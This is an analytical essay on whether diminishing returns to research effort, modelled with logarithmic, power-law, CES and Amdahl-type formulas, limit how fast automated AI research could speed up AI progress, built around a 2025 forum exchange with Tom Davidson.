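# Diminishing returns to research effort in models of AI progress, and whether they mean research spending should stop growing

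## Research effort, rates of progress and the two kinds of diminishing returns

Research has diminishing returns when each further addition of people, equipment and experiments brings less progress than the one before. Economists use formulas for this mostly to explain how whole economies grow. If AI systems take over much of AI research, research effort (the combined input of labour and experiments in a given period) could rise by orders of magnitude in a short time. AI forecasters need the same kind of formula to predict how the rate of progress would respond.

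One candidate formula makes the rate of progress a logarithm of research effort, so added effort raises the rate almost linearly at first and then by less and less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wrote down this formula and rejected it in a 2025 forum comment. One of his reasons was that, applied to other sciences, it would make expanding their research pointless past some level, which he thinks has never been true of any of them. His objection raises the question, for AI and other fields, of whether steeply diminishing returns are a reason to stop increasing research spending.

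### The 2025 exchange

The background to the exchange is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems improve AI software (algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model), without any more hardware. Two forces compete. Better AI systems do better research, which produces still better systems, but researchers make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Forethought judged from data on past software progress that the first force is probably stronger, but named two obstacles: training a new model can take months, and a fixed amount of computing power, or compute, limits how many experiments can run at once.

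Davidson took up the compute obstacle in April, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic's case, as he put it, is that machine learning is an experimental subject, that experiments take compute, and that past some point no number of automated researchers can get more out of the same machines. He made this precise with a CES function (the letters stand for "constant elasticity of substitution"), a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

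$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute, L is cognitive labour, α is the weight on compute, and ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a fixed supply of compute caps the pace of progress. The cap is about six times today's pace when ρ is −0.4, a value the research organisation Epoch AI took from an estimate for American manufacturing. Davidson thought values between −0.2 and 0 were more likely for AI research, in which case compute would become a bottleneck late or never.

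A forum commenter on the post objected to the model itself. The commenter estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in the thirteen years since AlexNet, an image-recognition network, while labour at the frontier had grown by three or maybe four, and by less after allowing for the inefficiency of large teams. The commenter argued that if compute and labour were poor substitutes, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago and companies would have lost interest in the other, but companies still want both.

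The commenter also proposed a thought experiment about a company with OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens, whose brains run ten times slower than human brains. The best of them are about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This company might well progress ten times more slowly than OpenAI. By symmetry, a company whose staff were ten times faster than OpenAI's, and all as good as its best researcher, should perhaps progress at least ten times faster. It would be surprising if the returns to better researchers stopped at exactly the level of OpenAI's current staff.

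Davidson found this objection to the simple model compelling, and suggested replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning those that use a fixed share, such as 1%, of the compute of the largest training run. He guessed that training runs have grown at least as fast as the companies' total compute. If so, the number of such experiments a company can run has if anything fallen a little over a decade, and the vast divergence between the two inputs disappears. The aliens were still a problem for the revised model, which implies that more compute would be useless to them because they could not even write the code for the experiments they already had enough compute to run. Davidson found that hard to believe, given that evolution got as far as it did with an enormous number of trials and almost no thought.

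His last attempt to defend a limit on the sceptic's behalf was the logarithm. Suppose that experiments have to run in series, each one waiting for the result of the one before, and that nobody can shorten them past a certain point. What then holds research back is the number of experiments that fit into a day, and a larger stock of compute does little about it. Davidson suggested representing this by something like

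$$\text{AI progress per week} = \log(1000 + L^{0.5} E^{0.5})$$

with L for labour and E for experiments. The intended picture is that the aliens sit where gains are still nearly linear, with much to win from faster and better staff, while a company that already works at today's level would struggle ever to multiply its pace by ten.

Davidson did not accept the argument, for three reasons. First, if the formula applied to other areas of science, there would be no point in scaling up research beyond a certain level, which, he wrote, "has never happened in practice". Second, the formula underestimates how much researchers could improve experiments and speed them up. Third, the formula gives a big benefit for the step from the aliens to today's OpenAI and a limited one for the step from today to superintelligence only if one cherry-picks the 1,000, the scale constant that sets where near-linear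 gains give way to logarithmic ones.

The complaint about cherry-picking is close to the commenter's point about coincidence, and it counts against any formula with a bend in it unless some independent measurement fixes where the bend lies. The point about better and faster experiments is specific to AI and depends on what very capable researchers could do with the machines they have. The appeal to other sciences applies most broadly but is the least developed. It rests on a historical claim that Davidson stated in half a sentence, and it draws a conclusion about spending from the shape of a curve alone, although whether more research is worth having also depends on its cost and the value of the progress. Davidson did accept part of the idea, writing that a serial bottleneck will apply to some extent.

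### Levels, rates and elasticities

The level of a technology is how good it has become, and the rate of progress is how much it improves per unit of time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure the level of AI software by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. As an illustration, they report that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to the performance of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The level rose from 1 to 700, while the rate averaged a factor of roughly 2.5 a year. A steady rate can produce a rise this large, so the technology could keep improving as fast as before even if extra effort stopped raising the rate altogether.

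Davidson's formula describes the rate of progress. He gave no unit for "AI progress per week", but gains in software efficiency multiply together, so the natural reading is a growth rate in per cent per week. From here on, "rate of progress" has that meaning.

The marginal return to effort is the extra progress from one more unit of effort. Suppose the rate of progress equals the square root of effort. At an effort of 100, the rate is 10, and one more unit adds about 0.05. At an effort of 10,000, the rate is 100, and one more unit adds about 0.005, a tenth as much.

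Elasticity expresses this response as the percentage change in the rate of progress when effort rises by 1%. In the square-root example, raising effort by 1%, from 100 to 101, raises the rate by about 0.5%, from 10 to about 10.05, so the elasticity is 0.5. It is also 0.5 at an effort of 10,000, because the elasticity of a power function is constant and equal to its exponent, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

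So we can conclude little from a falling marginal return alone. If the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of research effort, returns diminish from the first unit, but quadrupling effort still doubles the rate at any scale. A logarithmic relationship is a much stronger claim, because the elasticity (the percentage increase in the rate of progress from a 1% increase in effort) also eventually falls towards zero.

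### Labour and experiments as one number

Davidson's formula merges its two inputs before it takes the logarithm. Research effort, written x, is the square root of labour times experiments:

$$x = L^{0.5} E^{0.5} = \sqrt{L \times E}$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas form. Effort doubles if labour alone quadruples or if both inputs double. A hundred times as many researchers running the same number of experiments produce ten times the effort.

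The Cobb-Douglas form is the CES function at ρ = 0. Forethought points out that this form has no ceiling, so when the number of experiments is fixed, extra labour becomes less effective but never useless. The slowdown that Davidson wanted to represent therefore comes entirely from the logarithm around x, and it applies to compute as much as to labour. A company with ten times the researchers and ten times the experiments has ten times the effort, but the logarithm still gives diminishing returns to that total. This fits the explanation based on experiments in series, in which the slowdown doesn't depend on a shortage of either input.

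The equal exponents come from Davidson's assumption, in his original post, that progress responds equally to labour and compute. He defended it in the thread by citing top researchers' very high pay and their demands for more compute, which suggest that more of either input would still be valuable. One reply argued that high pay is weak evidence for this, because companies may hire famous researchers partly to impress investors, and because a small lead over competitors can bring large profits, so researchers could be paid highly even if they contribute little to progress.

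Davidson called the equal split a rough ballpark. In comments on another forecast, he thought a share of 0.4 for compute reasonable. If that is the exponent on experiments and the exponent on labour is 0.6, quadrupling labour multiplies effort by 2.3 instead of 2. He added that compute's share could approach 1 if researchers came to think vastly faster than today. The Cobb-Douglas form can't represent such a shift because its exponents are fixed, so it is safest for moderate changes in the balance between the inputs.

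### The Jones law of motion

Nothing so far allows for research becoming harder as a field advances. The standard way to add this is a law of motion from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. With research effort x in the place where they have research labour, it reads

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \theta \, x^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

A is the level of the technology, and Ȧ is the amount it rises per unit of time, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate, which is the rate of progress. The constant θ only sets the units. The exponent λ is the elasticity of the rate of progress with respect to current effort, meaning that 1% more effort now raises the current rate by about λ per cent. The exponent β measures how much past progress slows further progress. When the level is 1% higher, the same effort produces a rate of progress about β per cent lower.

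A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, and some have to wait for results that others have yet to produce. With λ = 0.75, a hundred times the effort gives about 32 times the rate of progress at an unchanged technology level. For AI research, Davidson has used a median of 0.4, while warning that little evidence pins it down, and has mentioned that another researcher sees some support for values as low as 0.2. The same increase in effort would multiply the rate by about 6 if λ is 0.4 and by about 2.5 if it is 0.2.

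A β above 0 means that researchers fish out the pond. They find the easier ideas first, and a better technology is harder to improve by the same percentage. This can happen without crowding, since a researcher who worked alone for a century could still run short of easy ideas. If β = 1, every doubling of the technology's level halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. With λ = 0.75, effort has to rise by a factor of about 2.5 to keep the growth rate steady through that doubling. Steady growth therefore requires growing effort, and Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have shown this pattern.

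The two effects also differ in timing. In an example that again uses λ = 0.75 and β = 1, a technology is improving by 50% a year when its funders multiply research effort by a hundred and hold it there. Stepping on toes acts at once, so the growth rate rises about 32-fold instead of a hundredfold. Fishing out acts only as progress accumulates. After just under two years, the technology is at 32 times its starting level and its growth rate is back to 50% a year, despite the hundredfold effort. Without the extra effort, the level would have roughly doubled in that time. The fall in the growth rate does not show that the money was wasted, because the technology is still about sixteen times better than it would have been.

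In a software intelligence explosion, a higher technology level, A, increases research effort. If better software lets the same hardware run proportionally more AI researchers while the number of experiments stays fixed, labour rises in proportion to A and effort rises with the square root of A. The growth rate is then proportional to A to the power λ/2 − β, so progress speeds up only if λ/2 exceeds β. At λ = 0.75, that requires a β below 0.375. Heavy stepping on toes (a low λ) can therefore prevent an explosion even where fishing out (β) is mild.

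Davidson offered his logarithmic formula as a case of severe stepping on toes. It depends only on current effort, not on the level of the technology, so it doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find. The imagined sceptic in his April post had relied on both effects, first a limit on how fast anyone can run experiments and then a slowdown as the easy discoveries run out, but the formula captures only the limit on speed.

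A field's history may not be enough to tell the two kinds of diminishing returns apart. If yearly effort and the technology level have both risen a hundredfold while the growth rate has stayed the same, the law fits with λ = β = 1, since the hundredfold gain from effort cancels a hundredfold loss from harder problems. It fits equally well with λ = β = 0.2, where the gain and the loss are both a factor of about 2.5. But if funders suddenly multiplied effort by another hundred, the rate of progress would at first rise by a factor of 100 under the first pair of values and about 2.5 under the second.

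## How the logarithmic formula behaves

Davidson gave his formula and described the shape he wanted it to have, but did not calculate any values from it. The calculations below are new, except for figures credited to a source.

### The formula taken literally

As written, the rate of progress is log(1000 + x), where x is the square root of labour times experiments. With no research effort at all, the natural logarithm gives a rate of 6.91. At x = 1,000 it gives 7.60. The first thousand units of effort therefore raise the rate by only 10%. (A different base for the logarithm rescales both figures and leaves the 10% unchanged.)

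Davidson wanted his slow aliens to have much to gain from better staff. Under the literal formula, however, a company that employs nobody and runs no experiments already progresses at 91% of the rate of a company at x = 1,000. Doubling the zero-effort rate takes an effort of 999,000, and multiplying it by ten takes about 10³⁰. A 1% increase in effort always raises the rate by less than 0.1%. The gains are nearly linear at first, as he intended, but they are added to a large base rate that doesn't depend on research.

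The simplest repair is to subtract that base rate:

$$\text{rate} = \log(1000 + x) - \log(1000) = \log\left(1 + \frac{x}{1000}\right)$$

With a general scale constant c in place of 1,000, this becomes

$$\text{rate} = \log\left(1 + \frac{x}{c}\right)$$

We added the repair, which is not in Davidson's comment. It makes the rate zero when effort is zero, which is reasonable for a whole field, though a single company that did no research could still copy advances from others. From here on, "the logarithmic formula" means this version. A further constant in front of the logarithm would set the units, but it cancels when we compare two rates, so we leave it out of the calculations.

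### Marginal return and elasticity

The marginal return is the slope of the curve:

$$\frac{d\,\text{rate}}{dx} = \frac{1}{c + x}$$

Subtracting a constant doesn't change a slope, so the original and repaired formulas have the same marginal return. It starts at 1/c, falls to half of that when effort x reaches c, and to a tenth at 9c. While effort is far below c, the slope hardly changes, so the formula is nearly linear. At x = 0.1c, the repaired formula gives a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.1 for a straight line with the same initial slope. At x = c, it gives 0.69, compared with 1 for the line. The curve bends gradually, and c marks only roughly where the bend lies.

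To get the elasticity, we multiply the marginal return by effort and divide by the rate:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{x}{(c + x)\,\log(1 + x/c)}$$

The elasticity is close to 1 at low effort and still 0.95 at 0.1c. It falls to 0.72 at c, 0.38 at 10c and 0.14 at 1,000c. Far above c, it is approximately 1 divided by the natural logarithm of x/c, so it keeps falling, but slowly. At a million times c, it is still about 0.07.

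In the terms of the Jones law of motion, the logarithmic formula has a β of zero and a λ that shrinks as effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues note that economists usually write the law with a constant λ, but they don't assume this in their own models, which therefore allow a curve like this one. Under the logarithmic formula, an estimate of λ from one period would apply only to effort near that period's level, and would be too optimistic for a much larger research programme.

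### How much effort a speed-up takes

Suppose today's effort is exactly c. The table shows the rate of progress at larger efforts under the logarithmic formula and, for comparison, under a power law with λ = 0.4, the median Davidson has used for AI research.

| Research effort, relative to today | Labour required if the number of experiments is fixed | Rate under the logarithm, relative to today | Elasticity of the logarithm at that effort | Rate under a power law with λ = 0.4 |
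|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.5 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.7 | 0.21 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 10 | 0.14 | 16 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 20 | 0.07 | 250 |

A tenfold speed-up takes about a thousand times the effort, or about a million times the labour if the number of experiments is fixed.

The logarithmic curve stays above the power law until effort has grown about 130-fold, because its elasticity starts at 0.72 and only gradually falls below 0.4. At a hundred times today's effort the two curves are almost level, so data from a field that had grown that much might fit either. The curves diverge at a thousand times today's effort and beyond. The expansions that matter for forecasts of automated AI research are that large, and few historical records cover so wide a range.

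The logarithmic curve has no ceiling. Once effort is well above c, each further doubling adds about as much to the rate of progress as today's rate. In the CES function with ρ below zero, by contrast, a fixed supply of compute sets a maximum. For equal weights on the two inputs, Forethought lists maxima of twice today's pace at ρ = −1, four times at −0.5, 32 times at −0.2 and about a thousand times at −0.1. The economic estimates of ρ that Davidson had heard of run from −1.2 to −0.15.

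Although the logarithmic formula has no ceiling, it can be more restrictive in practice than the CES formula, which has one. At ρ = −0.2 and with compute fixed, a tenfold speed-up takes about 800 times today's labour under the CES formula and a million times under the logarithmic one. The logarithmic formula passes the CES maximum of 32 only when labour has grown by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹, and a hundredfold speed-up would take about 10³⁰ times today's effort. Davidson's statement that one would "struggle to ever realistically 10X the pace of progress" describes the curve accurately. But it would be wrong to say that research stops responding to effort past some level, because the marginal return never reaches zero. Whether such a small return justifies its cost is a separate question.

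### When progress itself raises effort

In a software intelligence explosion with a fixed number of experiments, progress under the Jones law speeds up only when λ/2 exceeds β, the fishing-out exponent. We can put the logarithm into the same law by multiplying it by A to the power −β. The logarithm's elasticity then replaces λ in the condition. This elasticity falls as effort grows, so for progress to speed up, β must be below 0.36 at an effort of c, below 0.19 at 10c, and below about 0.07 at 1,000c.

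Any β above zero, however small, eventually ends the acceleration. With β = 0.1, which is mild fishing out, and effort starting at c, the growth rate rises until effort is about 140 times its starting level and the software is about 20,000 times better. The growth rate peaks at only about 2.7 times its starting value and then declines. Cunningham and colleagues warn more generally that a self-sustaining acceleration may later stop sustaining itself if the elasticities change, and they call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

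With no fishing out, growth would accelerate forever. The growth rate would keep rising with the logarithm of the technology level, so the level would grow faster than exponentially. This result may seem odd for a formula meant to represent severe diminishing returns, and it depends on reading "AI progress per week" as a percentage. An earlier blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) used a logarithmic argument to reach the opposite conclusion. It started from computer chess, where exponential improvements in inputs had brought only linear improvements in playing strength. The post argued that if the amount by which machine intelligence rises per unit of time is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence, growth is barely faster than linear and there is no explosion.

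Both arguments use a logarithm, which gives the number of units added in each period in the Princeton post and the percentage added in the growth-rate reading of Davidson's formula. A claim that AI research has "logarithmic returns" is therefore of very little use for prediction unless it specifies which quantity the logarithm describes.

### The choice of the scale constant

The table above assumed that today's effort equals c, but the formula doesn't require this. We can check Davidson's complaint about cherry-picking by varying today's position on the curve and calculating how much effort a company would need to progress ten times faster, and how much it would have to lose to progress ten times slower, like the aliens.

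| Today's effort | Increase in effort for ten times the rate | Reduction in effort for a tenth of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 16-fold | 10-fold |
| c | about 1,000-fold | 14-fold |
| 10c | about 2.6 billion-fold | 37-fold |

The complaint is largely right, because the forecast depends heavily on the ratio of today's effort to c, which has not been measured. If today's effort is 0.1c, a tenfold speed-up takes about 16 times the effort, which automated researchers could plausibly supply. Speeding progress up is then almost as easy as slowing it down, and the sceptic's argument fails. If today's effort is 10c, a tenfold speed-up is practically impossible.

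The sceptic also can't choose a very small c, because the formula has to fit the aliens. With experiments fixed, a 14-fold cut in effort means about 190 times less effective labour. The aliens think ten times more slowly, so they must also be worse researchers by a factor of 19. If today's effort is 10c, that factor rises to about 140, which is a lot for a company whose best researcher equals OpenAI's median technical employee. The story is most plausible if today's effort is between about c and a few times c.

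Effort in a fast-growing field doesn't stay in such a range for long. Davidson guessed in the same exchange that the cognitive labour in AI research had grown perhaps a hundredfold in a decade, while the number of near-frontier experiments had changed little. That would mean effort had grown about tenfold. If today's effort is c, it was 0.1c ten years ago, and the field has only just reached the bend. This could be true, but the argument depends on it, so a forecaster would want independent evidence for it.

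Measuring the elasticity would show how large today's effort x is relative to c, because the elasticity falls steadily as x/c rises. An elasticity of 0.75 puts today's effort at about 0.8c, and a tenfold speed-up then takes roughly 500 times the effort. An elasticity of 0.4 puts it at about 8c, and the same speed-up takes nearly 600 million times the effort. Under a power law the corresponding figures are about 22 and 316. Researchers modelling AI progress use values of λ across this whole range, so these values don't yet determine c. A single measurement would also have to assume that the logarithmic shape is right, and testing that requires elasticities at two or more very different levels of effort.

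The data that Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish would help only in part. Their paper shows that, on a steady growth path, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals what they call the return to research, which is λ/β in the notation of the Jones law. This ratio is useful for judging whether AI progress can accelerate by itself, but it combines stepping on toes with fishing out, and the scale constant concerns only stepping on toes. If companies reported both growth rates for many years and the ratio fell, effort might be moving past the bend, or the difficulty of finding new ideas might be rising faster than before.

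A survey that Forethought cites for a different purpose offers another possible check. Eli Lifland and Dan Kokotajlo, two AI forecasters, asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's top employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Suppose better staff count simply as more labour and the number of experiments stays the same. If a company of median employees is at 0.1c, a sixfold speed-up requires each top employee to be worth about 60 median ones. The figure is about 4,000 at c and about 30 billion at 10c.

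The last of these is absurd and the second is hard to believe, so the survey suggests that AI research is still below the bend. The evidence is weak because it consists of eight guesses about a situation none of the respondents has seen. The best researchers may also help mostly by choosing better experiments, which the formula can't represent as extra labour. Still, the survey counts against the sceptic's choice of c, and it is independent of the argument the formula was meant to support.

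The scale constant may also change over time, because the benefit of extra effort depends on how well a field can divide its work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, describes the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine work as a parameter missing from models of technological development.

In Davidson's formula c can't quite play this part, because a larger c postpones the bend but also lowers the return to the first unit of effort, which is 1/c. Multiplying the logarithm by c removes the side effect:

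$$\text{rate} = c\,\log\left(1 + \frac{x}{c}\right)$$

In this formula, the first unit of effort has the same return whatever the value of c. A larger c only means that more effort can be applied in parallel before returns fall off. If better coordination raises c as fast as effort grows, the rate of progress stays proportional to effort. But returns fall off immediately if effort jumps a thousandfold while methods of coordination stay the same.

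### A logarithm for technological progress as a whole

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use a closely related formula, which they credit to Phil Trammell. They write about technology in general instead of AI software, and argue that AI could bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main model is the Jones law with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. In their conservative scenario, total research effort grows about fivefold a year for the ten years after AI systems collectively match human researchers, which multiplies it by about ten million. Under the model, this growth produces more than three hundred years of progress at today's pace.

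They then consider, in a footnote, the possibility that progress comes to depend on experiments that researchers can only run one after another. For this case they replace the power law with

$$g = \theta \log S$$

where g is the growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers and θ is a constant. They choose the units of S so that the elasticity today is 3/4, and they leave out fishing out. Multiplying S by ten million then lifts the growth rate from 1.5% to 19.6% a year.

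The elasticity of log S is 1 divided by log S, so an elasticity of 3/4 today means that log S is 4/3. If growth equals θ log S, then growth of 1.5% today requires θ to be 1.125%. Multiplying the number of researchers by ten million adds 16.1 to log S, bringing it to about 17.45. Growth is then 19.6%, a 13-fold increase. A power law with λ = 0.75, which has the same elasticity today, would multiply growth by about 178,000 before accounting for fishing out. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that under the logarithm the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, especially once fishing out is included.

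If anything, their figure overstates growth under the logarithmic formula, because growth is 13 times faster only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, growth averages about seven times today's rate over the ten years, which amounts to about 70 years of progress at today's rate.

But this result depends on a detail of the formula. The repaired version of Davidson's formula, set to the same elasticity of 3/4 today and the same growth in effort, reaches 26 times today's rate by the end of the decade and delivers about 130 years of progress. The difference comes from the 1 inside log(1 + x/c), which makes the rate zero when effort is zero. The rate given by θ log S is already zero when the number of researchers is about 26% of today's, and it is negative below that. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that the number of researchers has grown by about 4% a year, so it was at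 26% of today's level roughly 34 years ago, when technological progress had plainly not stopped. They use the formula only for the future, where the rate never turns negative, but the early flattening that makes the formula fail for the past also lowers its forecasts of future progress.

Neither total accounts for fishing out. With β restored to 2.4, θ log S gives roughly 40 years of progress in the decade and the repaired formula gives roughly 50. Both are well short of a century, while the power law with the same β and the same present-day elasticity still gives about three centuries.

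## Which research processes produce which curve

We can rarely tell a power law from a logarithm using historical records, so the choice has to rest partly on how research works. Researchers have to do some steps in order, they sometimes repeat one another's work, they try many ideas and keep the best, and they need equipment as well as people. Each of these facts implies a curve for the rate of progress, but small changes in the assumptions can turn a power law into a logarithm, or a logarithm into a curve that levels off at a ceiling.

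### Experiments that must run in sequence

Computer engineers met the problem of indivisible work long before AI forecasters did. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued that the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits what additional processors can achieve. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, writes the argument as

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + p/N}$$

Here s is the share of the work that must run in sequence, p is the rest, and N is the number of processors. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/s.

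Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days. Ten of those days go to experiments that each depend on the result of the one before, and the team could divide the other 90 days of work among any number of people and machines. With ten times the effort, the project takes 19 days (5.3 times as fast). With a hundred times the effort it takes 10.9 days (9.2 times as fast), and with a thousand times, 10.1 days (9.9 times as fast). No amount of effort brings it below ten days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10.

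This curve has a ceiling and flattens much sooner than a logarithm does. Its elasticity is 0.9 at the start, 0.47 at ten times the effort, 0.08 at a hundred times and below 0.01 at a thousand times. The logarithmic formula still has an elasticity of 0.14 at a thousand times the effort, if today's effort equals the scale constant.

Davidson's formula therefore doesn't match his verbal argument. If only so many experiments fit into a week, progress has a maximum pace, but his formula sets no maximum. A sceptic who accepts the verbal argument should use something like Amdahl's law, and one who prefers the logarithm needs a different account of how research works.

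One such story is that work becomes steadily harder to divide as the staff grows. Suppose the number of jobs that researchers could usefully do at the same time varies from week to week. There is always at least one. In half of all weeks there are at least two, in a third of weeks at least three, and in general a proportion 1/n of weeks offers at least n jobs. The first researcher is then always useful, the second is useful half the time and the third a third of the time. The number of jobs that n researchers complete in an average week is

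$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n} \approx \ln n + 0.58$$

A hundred researchers complete 5.2 jobs a week, and 10,000 complete 9.8.

Output grows logarithmically only if the proportion of weeks with at least n jobs falls at exactly this rate. If it falls as 1/√n, output grows roughly as 2√n, a power law with λ = 0.5, and 10,000 researchers complete about 200 jobs a week. If it falls as 1/n², output never exceeds about 1.64 jobs a week, however many researchers there are. Logarithmic growth lies on the border between power laws and ceilings. Real research might be near that border, but a serial bottleneck alone is no reason to expect it.

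Computing has a precedent for this kind of logarithm. Flynn (1972), in *Some Computer Organizations and Their Effectiveness*, discusses Marvin Minsky's conjecture that a parallel computer's performance rises with the logarithm of the number of processors. Flynn explained it by nested branching. In these machines, all processors execute the same instruction on different data. When a program branches, the processors whose data require one branch wait while the others execute theirs, and a branch within a branch divides the working group again. Research staff can be in a similar position when an experimental result makes some of their prepared work irrelevant.

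Parallel computing also gives a reason for caution about such formulas. Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had three scientific programs whose sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. Amdahl's law implies speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200 on their machine with 1,024 processors, but they reported 1,016 to 1,021. They had enlarged the problems along with the machine, for instance by using finer grids, while the sequential parts, such as loading the program, stayed about the same size. Gustafson argued that users of a bigger computer normally do this, so it is more realistic to hold the running time constant than the problem size. If the sequential share is 10% of the running time on the parallel machine, his version of the formula gives a speed-up of about 90 for a hundred processors, compared with 9.2 in the project example.

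A laboratory with a hundred times the effort would also start more and larger projects, besides speeding up its existing one. How much this helps depends on whether the projects need one another's results. If a field advances along many independent lines, pursuing a hundred at once can produce up to a hundred times the progress, although no single line moves any faster. But where each advance builds on the last, the extra projects must wait for earlier results, and Amdahl's limit applies.

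The share of research that must be done in sequence also differs between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts larger speed-ups from AI in mathematics and computational biology, which researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, than in high-energy physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

The sequential share can also change within a field. Flynn objected that Amdahl's argument treats the programs and algorithms of the day as permanent and overlooks that sequential work might overlap with parallel work. Davidson similarly objected that researchers could improve and speed up their experiments. In the project example, suppose that six of the ten sequential days go to thinking and writing code between experiments and four go to waiting for the machines. Researchers who think a hundred times faster cut the six days to about an hour and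 a half, which raises the ceiling from 10 to about 25. If they also halve the waiting by stopping each experiment as soon as its outcome is clear, the ceiling rises to nearly 50. Adding researchers who work at the old speed could not shorten the thinking, so the ceiling can limit a larger workforce even if it would be much higher for a faster one. Faster researchers would still face a ceiling because some machine time is left.

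### Duplicated work

Research can also slow down without any sequence of experiments if several people spend effort on an idea that needed only one of them. Imagine a field with 100 ideas within reach this year, all equally easy to find, in which each unit of effort finds one of them at random. The expected number of different ideas that x units of effort find is

$$100\,(1 - 0.99^{x}) \approx 100\,(1 - e^{-x/100})$$

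Duplication among equally easy ideas puts a ceiling on how many ideas research can find. With 100 such ideas within reach, ten units of research effort find 9.6, 100 units find 63 and 500 units find 99. If each year's discoveries bring another 100 ideas within reach, the field can keep advancing forever, but never by more than 100 ideas a year.

Real ideas differ in how easily people find them, and this changes the curve. Suppose ideas fall into groups, and a unit of effort has a 1 in 10 chance of finding any given idea in the easiest group, 1 in 100 in the next, 1 in 1,000 in the one after that, and so on. If every group contains ten ideas, 100 units of effort find about 17 ideas and 1,000 units find about 27. Each tenfold increase in effort makes one more group accessible and adds ten ideas, so the total grows logarithmically. If each group instead contains twice as many ideas as the easier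 one before it, a tenfold increase in effort roughly doubles the yield, so the total follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) allows for duplication with a constant λ below 1. By the reasoning above, this is right if each harder group of ideas is larger than the one before by the same factor. Nobody has counted the undiscovered ideas in a field, so the constant λ is more a convenient assumption than a finding. If there is a hardest group, either curve would reach a ceiling once researchers got to it.

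Coordination can remove much of the waste. If somebody assigns the 100 equally easy ideas in advance, 100 units of effort find all of them instead of 63. AI researchers may coordinate better than people, because copies of one system can share what each has learned. In the comments on the Forethought post, one participant imagined an advance that takes 1,000 experiments. A human expert might see ten of them, while an AI system could learn from all of them. The reply was that people in the same laboratory also learn from one another's experiments, with some losses. Even perfect coordination cannot raise the ceiling of 100 ideas a year, so a 101st researcher would have nothing to do that year.

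### Keeping the best of many attempts

Much research consists of trying many versions of something and keeping the best one. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, starts from the fact that if the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution, the nth attempt has a 1/n chance of being a record, meaning the best so far. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, whatever the distribution. On average, a hundred attempts produce about five records, and a million produce about fourteen.

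How much each record improves on the last depends on the distribution's upper tail, which describes how common very good ideas are. Jones shows that after n attempts, the chance that the next one is better than the best so far is about 1/n for any continuous distribution. The best attempt should therefore lie near the quality that a single attempt exceeds with probability 1/n. In an exponential tail, the probability of exceeding quality z is e^(−θz). Setting this equal to 1/n gives z = (ln n)/θ, so the best attempt improves with the logarithm of n. In a Pareto tail, which is much fatter, the probability is z^(−β), which gives z = n^(1/β), so the best attempt improves as a power of n.

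| Distribution of idea quality | How the best of n attempts grows | Increase in the expected best from 100 to 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Towards a ceiling | 1% |
| Normal | As the square root of log n | 1.5-fold |
| Exponential | As log n | 1.9-fold |
| Pareto with β = 2 | As the square root of n | 10-fold |

Combining best-of-n search with a serial bottleneck gives Davidson's formula a better foundation than his own argument did. Suppose a laboratory works in rounds of fixed length. In each round it tests many changes to its current system in parallel, adopts the best one, and starts the next round from the result. More effort can't add rounds, but it lets the laboratory test more changes in each one. If the percentage gains from these changes have an exponential tail, the rate of progress rises with the logarithm of the number tested per round.

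The curve is also nearly linear at low effort, because when most rounds produce no worthwhile candidate, doubling effort nearly doubles the chance of having one. If the number of candidates in a round follows a Poisson distribution with mean x/c, raising effort from c to 10c multiplies the expected gain by 3.6, compared with 3.5 under log(1 + x/c). The two curves stay within 7% of each other up to a thousandfold increase in effort.

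The scale constant c is then the effort that produces one worthwhile candidate per round, and a company could at least try to count its candidates. AI companies presumably test many candidates at a time. If so, they are already well above c, and more effort of the same kind would bring them little.

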